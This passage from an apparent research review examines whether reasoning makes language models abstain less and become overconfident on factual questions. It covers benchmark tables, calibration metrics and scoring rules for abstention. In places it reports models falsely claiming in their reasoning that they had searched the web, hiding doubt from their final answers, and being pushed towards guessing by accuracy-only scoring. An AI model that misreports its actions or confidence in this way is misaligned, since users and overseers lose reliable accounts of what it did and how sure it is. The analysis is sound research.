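|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 71.8 ± 2.1 | 20.5 ± 2.1 | 7.7 ± 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 68.6 ± 2.5 | 16.7 ± 3.3 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 75.0 ± 5.3 | 22.4 ± 5.3 | 2.6 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 73.7 ± 6.1 | 25.0 ± 4.9 | 1.3 ± 1.5 |
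| DeepSeek V3.1, no thinking | 67.9 ± 4.9 | 32.1 ± 4.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 71.2 ± 3.2 | 28.8 ± 3.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 58.3 ± 5.3 | 38.5 ± 4.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 63.5 ± 3.8 | 36.5 ± 3.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal | 59.6 ± 3.8 | 35.3 ± 6.1 | 5.1 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low | 60.3 ± 3.3 | 7.1 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 64.1 ± 4.7 | 14.7 ± 2.5 | 21.2 ± 5.3 |
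| GPT-5 Mini, high | 64.7 ± 4.4 | 26.3 ± 5.3 | 9.0 ± 1.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is a weak counterexample to any universal rule that reasoning makes models abstain less. Its abstention rate nearly doubled with thinking, but the difference comes to fewer than three questions out of 39. The error bars cover only the variation from repeating the same questions, and leave out the choice of questions, which adds roughly 6 points of uncertainty for a rate near 15%. The additional abstentions also replaced some correct answers, as the share of wrong answers fell by 3.8 points and the share of right ones by 3.2.

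The DeepSeek models hardly abstained on the FlagEval questions in either mode, so they had almost no room to abstain less. By contrast, in Zeng and colleagues' SimpleQA results, V3 declined 480 questions and R1 declined 81. The difference may be because the FlagEval questions were much easier for V3, which got 75% of them right, compared with 21% on SimpleQA.

GPT-5 Mini shows the largest changes. From minimal to low reasoning effort, its abstention rate rose by 28 points and its error rate fell by 28, with almost no change in correct answers. From low to high effort, its abstention rate fell by 24 points, while correct answers rose by 4 points and wrong answers by 19. A little reasoning seems to have helped the model abstain on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and further reasoning mostly led it to answer anyway. The full-size GPT-5 abstained on 1 to 3% of the questions at every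 effort level.

### Rewards for final answers

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in reinforcement learning push models towards definite answers. If every training problem has a checkable answer, training never rewards a model for saying that a problem can't be solved.

They could test part of this on Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, recall fell from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. Both falls are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny compared with the 20 and 28 points in the main comparison.

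The counts from Zeng and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning has little direct effect. Nearly the whole drop in "not attempted" responses already appears in models trained only to imitate reasoning traces. With reinforcement learning added, the count was 1 higher for the 14B models and 13 lower for the 32B models. However, the traces came from DeepSeek's R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A reward could have taught R1 to always answer, and the smaller models could have copied the habit. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

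Tsvilodub and colleagues show experimentally that rewarding only the final response doesn't necessarily reduce abstention. About 60% of their training questions were unanswerable, and abstaining on those counted as correct. Rewarding only correctness raised abstention on unanswerable questions, lowered accuracy on answerable ones by about 2 points, and left the traces nearly as long as before. The effect on abstention seems to depend on whether the training includes questions on which abstaining is the right response.

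### Invented context and lost doubt

Another proposed explanation is that a reasoning trace gives the model room to fill in information missing from the question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that s1.1 and similar models often made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Tsvilodub and colleagues saw traces in which the model estimated a missing number, such as how many students a campus usually has, and used it in the calculation. Both groups based this on reading examples, so it is unclear what share of the failures this explains.

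Tsvilodub and colleagues measured when models first mention missing information in their reasoning traces. On unanswerable questions, the models did so within about the first quarter of the trace. The researchers infer that models identify the problem early and then keep reasoning. That may be right, but the prompt told the models that information might be missing, so an early mention could just repeat the prompt.

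When asked about obscure facts, a model can invent a source. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no access to web search in the FlagEval tests, yet in about 40% of cases the summaries of its reasoning included a claim that it had searched. It never abstained. The invented searches may have made its answers seem better supported, or they may be a stylistic habit with no effect on the answers.

Other models express doubt in the trace but leave it out of the answer, as in the responses to false claims discussed earlier. The FlagEval team had GPT-4.1 Mini compare the certainty of each trace with that of the answer. The two conflicted in 12% of DeepSeek V3.1's responses to the factual questions, 22% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 67 to 70% of GPT-OSS 120B's. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25 to 85% of their responses across six benchmarks, against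 4 to 28% for comparison models. So reasoning models express more doubt, even in studies where they abstain less.

Doubt in a reasoning trace does not necessarily mean that the model knows it should abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader read the traces as well as the answers, recall rose but precision fell. The traces also expressed doubt about questions that did have answers, especially the traces of s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A model that abstained whenever its trace contained doubt would decline many questions that it could have answered.

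### Differences in developers' training

Some of the variation must come from training that has little to do with reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini are both reasoning models, but their abstention rates on SimpleQA differed by about 50 percentage points. Training aimed at abstention can produce gaps this large. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3% after such training, although it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

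Claude Sonnet 4 may be another example. On questions where it abstained only with thinking on, its trace usually began with a note that the question might need a search and that the model should be careful about what it stated. That looks like a habit from training, but the FlagEval team saw only the traces, so any claim about what Anthropic rewarded is a guess.

GPT-5 Mini abstained on 33% of the questions at low effort and 9% at high effort, a gap that differences between developers can't explain. Perhaps a longer trace gives a model more chances to come up with a candidate answer, and having one makes it less likely to decline. OpenAI may also have trained the model to behave differently at each setting. The FlagEval results can't separate these possibilities because they cover only 39 questions and don't show how the model was trained.

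## Does a model grow more confident as it reasons, and is the added confidence earned?

On mathematics and science problems, training a model to reason brings its stated confidence much closer to its accuracy. On short factual questions, especially obscure ones, models tend to be overconfident whether or not they reason. More reasoning either changes little or makes them more certain without making them right much more often. DeepSeek's R1 is a partial exception.

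### How and when to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasoning model asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct answer is 1969.

Researchers can instead measure the probability the model gave to the token "1961" as it wrote the answer. That probability can be misleading after a reasoning trace. If the trace ends with "so 1961 is most plausible", the model is very likely to write 1961 next, however weak its reasons were.

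Agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem because each run starts a new trace. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100% on this measure. Developers of closed reasoning models generally don't reveal token probabilities, so most of the studies below rely on the confidence percentages that models state in their answers.

It also matters when a model is asked for its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) first asks a model how likely it is to solve a problem, and tells it not to try. The model then attempts the problem, and a third prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks how likely the answer is to be right. Measuring confidence during reasoning would require interrupting the trace. Most of the studies below instead compare finished answers at different levels of effort, which shows the effect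 of a larger budget but not how confidence changes within one trace.

Mei and colleagues also gave the trace about Johns and Serra to a fresh copy of the model and instructed it to look for flaws. The copy found that the date was based on guesses about the artists' lives, and gave 1961 a 20% chance of being right. Across three difficult benchmarks, such reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, nearly doubling the share of its answers with 90 to 95% confidence.

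The improvement may not mean that the reviewers could tell good answers from bad ones. An instruction to find flaws probably lowers confidence in right answers too. On SimpleQA, where every model in the study got less than 40% right, lowering confidence in every answer would reduce the calibration error anyway. When the instruction didn't mention flaws, the average error on SimpleQA went up.

### How accuracy and overconfidence can rise together

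Suppose a model answers 100 questions with little reasoning, gets 40 right and states an average confidence of 60%. With more reasoning, it gets 50 right and states an average confidence of 80%. Its accuracy has risen by 10 points and its confidence by 20, so only half of the added confidence was earned. Its overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, has grown from 20 points to 30.

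The expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than this gap. It equals the gap if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence it states. Average confidence is therefore at most

accuracy + ECE

and this makes it possible to work out roughly what happened to confidence when a study reports only the other two numbers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mei and colleagues found that going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points. The models became more confident, and their accuracy rose by twice as much.

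A low ECE may just reflect high accuracy, and doesn't mean that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found that the reasoning models' ECE was lower on benchmarks where their accuracy was higher. The correlation between ECE and accuracy ranged from −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Raising or lowering every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it.

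### Longer reasoning and confident errors

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three reasoning depths each. On SimpleQA, deeper reasoning raised accuracy a little and expected calibration error (ECE) much more. Over all five benchmarks, the models gave more answers with very high confidence as depth increased, and a smaller share of the answers given with 90 to 95% confidence was right. This is fairly direct evidence of unearned confidence, though it covers only two models from early 2025.

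Mei and colleagues also found that, on questions a model got wrong at every reasoning depth, expected calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the lowest depth to the highest. They conclude that deeper reasoning reinforces mistaken lines of thought.

The choice of questions makes this result weaker than it looks. If every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero at every level of confidence, so expected calibration error (ECE) equals the average confidence. Any rise in confidence then counts as worse calibration, even in a model with no calibration problem.

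Suppose a model states 50% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 50 right. With more reasoning, it states 80% on each and gets those 50 and another 30 right. It is perfectly calibrated both times. But on the 20 questions it missed both times, its ECE rises from 0.5 to 0.8. On the 50 it got right both times, its ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which would look like a large improvement.

The rises of 7 and 2 points show only that the models became somewhat more confident on questions they couldn't answer. To find out whether reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, we would need to compare these rises with the change on questions the models got right at every depth. A 7-point rise on wrong answers would be worrying if confidence in right answers stayed the same, but much less so if it rose by 20 points.

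Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest why confidence might grow without accuracy. In their account, the first few words of a model's reasoning establish a hypothesis. The later text depends on those words, so it tends to agree with the hypothesis, and the model treats this agreement as evidence and becomes more confident. A longer trace therefore adds apparent support for the initial hypothesis, whether or not it is correct.

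Reasoning may well add unearned confidence sometimes, but the mathematical argument for this doesn't show that it does. The argument assumes that whether the answer is right depends only on the first guess. Under that assumption, reasoning can never correct an error, so any confidence it adds is unearned by definition.

Their experiment doesn't fit the assumption either. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama 3.1 8B, an older model without reasoning training, and used prompts to make it reason more or less. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The overconfidence gap therefore roughly halved, from 49 points to 25, which is nearly the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

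The paper's case for drift depends on its ECE values, which were highest with a brief chain of reasoning. But these values range from 0.015 to 0.104, far below the gaps of 0.25 to 0.49 that the paper reports for the same answers. Since ECE can't be smaller than the gap, at least one set of numbers must be wrong. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the researchers note that uncertain responses may have been more likely to be excluded. They tested their larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning. The study therefore adds little evidence in either direction.

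It also matters whether the model or the researchers set the length of the reasoning. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower confidence and accuracy, most clearly in R1. This doesn't contradict the results on deeper reasoning, because models probably write more when a question is hard and are less sure of the answer for the same reason.

### Judging the strength of evidence, and searching for it

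In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) studied a task closer to the mixed claims discussed earlier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches confidence labels to many statements in its reports, based on the available evidence and the degree of expert agreement. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess whether the experts had written "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". They built a similar test from 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

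In this study, a model is overconfident if it rates the evidence as stronger than the experts did. This differs from being too sure of its own answer, since a model could be certain that the right label is "low".

Lacombe and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. Its overconfidence rose from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens on the climate statements, and from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on the cancer classifications. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a very small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points, so the early gain could be due to chance.

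Gemini 2.5 Flash became much more overconfident with reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that it was neutral on fewer mixed claims when it reasoned. But the reported peaks in overconfidence came at reasoning budgets of a few hundred tokens. They show that some reasoning made the model overrate the evidence, but they don't show that its overconfidence kept growing as it reasoned longer.

Web search had a much larger effect than reasoning. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models lack information more than they lack reasoning. However, the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label in brackets at the end of the sentence, so a model with search could have found the sentence and copied the label. The researchers report no control for this. The result shows that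 search helps when the answer is online, but it is weak evidence about whether models can weigh the evidence they find.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), however, search made models' estimates worse overall in a small preliminary test. The models estimated statistics such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the true values from raw survey data, and the exact figures don't appear in published sources. With search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 may have improved. Perhaps the models found a published figure for a slightly different population and relied on it too heavily.

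In the main experiment, nine reasoning models answered 400 such questions without search, at up to three levels of effort. Each model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Across all models, this share didn't change significantly with effort. The ranges widened relative to the estimates as effort increased, so the models expressed slightly less certainty when they reasoned more, but they were still far too confident.

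The effort levels aren't entirely comparable, because DeepSeek's model used up its budget on 89% of the questions at low effort without giving an answer, and the questions it did answer were probably easier. The choice of model mattered more than effort. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, while those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less than 10% of the time.

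### Where reasoning improves confidence

Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning can improve calibration. The table shows their results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on SimpleQA. R1-Distill is Qwen2.5-32B's base model after training on reasoning traces, and Skywork is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
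|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork 32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

Much of the improvement in ECE on AIME comes from getting more problems right. But Skywork was less accurate than R1-Distill and still better calibrated, so its average confidence must have been lower. AUROC also rose, from 0.695 to 0.928 across the three 32B models, which means the reasoning models' confidence scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones much better.

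This makes sense for mathematics, where mistakes often lead to contradictions, and finding a contradiction is a good reason to lower confidence. The effect of the training may have carried over to other subjects, since Skywork's reinforcement learning used mathematics and its calibration improved on science questions too.

In Kale's experiment, each model gives one answer per question, and Kale compares both of the model's confidence estimates with that answer. Accuracy is therefore the same for both estimates, so any change in ECE comes from the change in confidence.

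| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4, local Marathi facts | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
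| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, local Marathi facts | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before it tried the mathematics problems did not predict which ones it would get right, but its confidence afterward was quite informative. Working on logic puzzles made the model more confident, but its calibration worsened (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well (AUROC fell). GPT-5.4 became better calibrated on the same puzzles, so the subject alone doesn't determine the effect.

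Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, so the experiment tests the effect of producing an answer more than that of long reasoning. The limit may also have cut off some puzzle solutions, which would make the logic results harder to interpret.

### Factual questions

On the 750 trivia questions in Kale's experiment, both models' expected calibration error (ECE) was within 0.01 of its earlier value after they answered, and the small increases in AUROC could be due to chance.

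Zeng and colleagues' results on SimpleQA are similar in that the training that made the models much better at judging their solutions to mathematics problems barely improved their ability to tell which of their factual answers were right. In the first table, ECE varies a good deal between models, but AUROC is about 0.61 for all three 32B models and rises only from 0.695 for V3 to 0.705 for R1.

ECE leaves out abstentions, and the reasoning models abstained much less, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of model on the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both attempted. The last column shows the upper limit on average confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE.

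| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning training | 12.5% | 0.598 | 72% |
| 14B, trained on traces | 10.5% | 0.692 | 80% |
| 14B, then reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 0.684 | 78% |
| 32B, no reasoning training | 17.4% | 0.591 | 77% |
| 32B, trained on traces | 17.5% | 0.640 | 82% |
| 32B, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 0.600 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77% |
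| DeepSeek R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66% |

The small models seem to have become 5 to 8 points more confident after training on traces, with no gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning reversed most of this increase in the 32B model but very little of it in the 14B one. These models were already overconfident by around 60 points before any reasoning training, so reasoning accounts for only a small part of their overconfidence.

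R1 was less confident than V3 and more often right. This is the best evidence that a reasoning model can be better calibrated on facts, and it agrees with Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o. However, R1's training differed from V3's in more than the addition of reasoning, and those other differences may explain some of the improvement.

R1's advantage also depended on when the researchers asked for its confidence. The figures above come from prompts that requested an answer and a confidence together. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the confidence in a separate second turn, R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, slightly worse than V3's 0.500, while the two Qwen models without reasoning training improved by more than 0.1. Perhaps the doubts in R1's reasoning affected its stated confidence more when it gave both together than when it rated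 a finished answer.

The results on local Marathi facts don't fit the idea that reasoning always inflates confidence. Native speakers wrote 201 questions about regional news, such as which city a party leader was visiting in 2023. Both models were badly overconfident before answering, and their expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than 0.12 afterward. However, deeper reasoning made calibration worse in Mei and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, which also contains many obscure questions.

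One possible explanation is that a model's attempt to recall a fact shows whether it can, and that further reasoning adds no information about this. A model may predict that it can name the city the politician visited, then fail to produce a name when it tries to answer. A longer trace after that point mostly adds arguments for a guess. GPT-5 Mini's abstentions, which were most frequent at low effort, fit this pattern. No study has tested the explanation directly. A direct test would ask the same model for its confidence before it answers, after a short trace and after a long one, on the same factual questions.

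For now, high stated confidence after a long reasoning trace is not much better evidence that a factual answer is correct than the same confidence after a short one. If further reasoning changes the model's stated confidence on a question of pure recall, the change is probably unearned unless the model also found new information, for instance by searching.

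## How many points should an abstention be worth?

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, an abstention should earn t points, where t is the lowest probability of being right at which the user would still want the answer. Someone who would rather have no answer than one with less than a 75% chance of being right should award 0.75 points for "I don't know". A test that counts only right answers gives 0 points for abstaining, which implies that any guess is better than none. Choosing t is difficult because people use models for different things.

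### The break-even probability

Take a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts L points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays when p is greater than L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L) = t

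If the penalty L is 3, for example, the threshold t is 0.75. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. With a 70% chance, it would score 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points on average, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9.

A test can create the same incentive without deducting points. If a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, the model can expect p points from answering and t from abstaining, so it should again answer when p is above t. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes the two versions as strategically equivalent. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this version into the one with deductions. A right answer still scores 1, an abstention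 scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), which is −L.

The rule is much older than language models. Researchers usually credit it to C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that can classify an input or reject it. OpenAI notes that some standardized tests have long deducted points for wrong answers. On a multiple-choice test with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer gives a threshold of 20%. A blind guess has the same chance of being right, so blind guessing neither gains nor loses points on average.

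The rule gives a model a reason to answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model knows that chance. Small misjudgments near the threshold lower the expected score only slightly. When a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t, a model that answers with a chance p of being right, where p is below t, loses an expected t − p points compared with abstaining. For example, a model that answers with a 70% chance of being right under a 75% threshold loses an expected 0.05 points.

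### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

A test that counts only right answers has L = 0. The threshold is then also 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues prove this under three assumptions: an abstention scores 0, the grader would accept at least one answer, and the number of possible answers is finite. Even if the model doesn't know which answer the grader would accept, the answers' chances of being accepted must add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a chance above zero, which gives it a higher expected score than abstaining. In the earlier birthday example, the chances of the 365 dates add up to 1, so the best guess has at least a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

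If a question has no acceptable answer, a guess and an abstention both score 0. Abstaining scores higher than guessing only if the test gives credit for abstentions or penalises errors.

The proof is about what the scoring rewards. A developer can still train a model to abstain, but that model will tend to have lower accuracy than an equally knowledgeable model that guesses. Developers use test scores to choose their data, their training methods and the version they release, so Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores keep selecting for guessing. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how strong the effect is.

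### Converting between notations

Papers write the same rule with different symbols and different scores. Ravikumar gives a formula that covers all of them:

t = (abstention score − wrong score) / (right score − wrong score)

For example, a test that gives 4 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer has t = (1 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.4, which corresponds to L = 2/3. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which all scores lie between −1 and 1.

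| Source | Right | Abstention | Wrong | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty | 1 | 0 | −L | t = L/(1 + L) |
| Kalai and colleagues, with a reward | 1 | t | 0 | L = t/(1 − t) |
| Ravikumar | 1 | 0 | −λ | L = λ, t = p* |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 1 − τ | 0 | −τ | t = τ, L = τ/(1 − τ) |
| Wu and colleagues, scaled version | 1 | 2t − 1 | −1 | same t |

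The conversion between threshold and penalty is easy to get wrong. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a 2025 preprint of the paper by Kalai and colleagues pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points. The correct penalty is 3, and a penalty of 2 gives a threshold of about 67%.

Scores on different scales also look very different. If U is the average score with a penalty and R is the average score with an abstention reward, then

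R = t + (1 − t)U

At t = 0.75, a model with U = −0.5 has R = 0.625. This is worse than always abstaining, which would score R = 0.75, but it looks less alarming than the negative U.

### GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, given earlier, show how much the penalty L matters. Per 100 questions, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and GPT-5 Mini (gpt-5-thinking-mini on OpenAI's page) scores 22 − 26L.

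| Penalty L | Threshold t | GPT-5 Mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 13.3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini leads only while 49L is less than 2, which means L below about 0.04 and t below about 4%. This 4% has a simple interpretation. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than GPT-5 Mini and got 2 more right, so on balance about 4% of the additional answers were right. In general, a model that answers more questions and gets more of them right leads only if its additional answers are right more often than t.

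The crossover shifts somewhat between runs. When Kalai and colleagues repeated the test, GPT-5 Mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The crossover in that run was a penalty of about 0.08, or a threshold of about 8%. Hardly anyone looking up a fact would accept an answer with only about an 8% chance of being right, so the conclusion is the same in both runs.

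The rerun also suggests that GPT-5 Mini had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly. When the researchers told it never to abstain, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, but its accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, so roughly 9% of the additional answers were right. For anyone whose threshold is above about 9%, declining those questions as a group was therefore better than answering them.

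Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a user who needs at least an even chance of a right answer would do better not to ask either of them about questions like these. On the scale that rewards abstention, Moon expresses a model's gain over always abstaining as

coverage × (accuracy on attempted questions − t)

By this measure, GPT-5 Mini stops being worth consulting at a threshold of 46%, and o4-mini at 24%.

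### Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking

In the second example, the two versions of the model are much closer. Using the percentages from the *FlagEval Findings Report* given earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 68.6 − 16.7L with thinking and 71.8 − 20.5L without it. Its accuracy is higher without thinking.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.6 | 71.8 |
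| 0.84 | 0.46 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 18.5 | 10.3 |

Without thinking, the model answered 7 percentage points more of the questions, with 3.2 points of those answers right and 3.8 wrong. The ranking of the two modes therefore flips at L = 3.2/3.8, or about 0.84, which corresponds to t of about 0.46. A user who would accept answers with a 40% chance of being right should turn thinking off, and one who wants at least 50% should turn it on.

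The figures are too imprecise for that advice to be useful. The gaps of 3.2 and 3.8 points lie within the error bars, and each amounts to less than two questions, since one question out of 39 is worth 2.6 points. If the thinking version had got one more question right instead of wrong in all four runs, the flip would come at t of about 0.09. If it had got one more wrong instead of right, the flip would come at about 0.82. The data are therefore compatible with almost any crossover, and the example shows only how to calculate one.

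### Scoring a stated probability

A score with a single threshold depends only on whether the model answers and whether it is right. At t = 0.75, a model that is 76% sure of an answer gets the same score for it as a model that is 99% sure. If the model also states a probability s that its answer is right, the test can score that number too.

A scoring rule for stated probabilities is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual confidence. Some natural scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a test deducts the distance between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 70% confident has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points if it states 70%, but only 0.3 if it states 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

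Squaring the distance solves the problem. The expected penalty is then 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for the honest report and still 0.3 for the claim of certainty. The squared distance (s − y)² is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rule. Imagine giving the same question once at every threshold from 0 to 1, to a model that answers whenever s exceeds t. Wrong answers score 0 and abstentions score t. At thresholds below s, the model answers and scores y. At thresholds above s, it abstains and scores t. Its average score is therefore

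s × y + (the integral of t from s to 1) = sy + (1 − s²)/2

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and we can rewrite the average as

(1 + y)/2 − (s − y)²/2

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 1/2 for a wrong one. The second term is minus half the Brier score.

| Stated probability s | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.095 |
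| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an answer's real chance of being right is p, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence s equals p, and any other value of s lowers it by (s − p)²/2. A model that gives a confidence of 90% when it is right 70% of the time loses 0.02 points per question on average. The loss is small because the model would answer when it should abstain only at thresholds between 70% and 90%, and at most of those thresholds the two choices have similar expected scores.

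Wu and colleagues derive the same result on a scale from −1 to 1, where it becomes y − (s − y)². They also show that any weighting, equal or not, produces a proper scoring rule if it gives every threshold some weight. Putting extra weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic rule, which punishes confident errors more. Moon credits Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016) with the more general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means deciding how much weight to give each possible penalty for an error.

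The reward for being right matters because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that, under the Brier score alone, a right answer given with less than 50% confidence scores lower than a wrong one given with the same confidence. At 20% confidence, the right answer loses 0.64 points and the wrong one 0.04. A model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it a 0% chance of being right. With the correctness term, a right answer always scores s points more than a wrong one with the same confidence.

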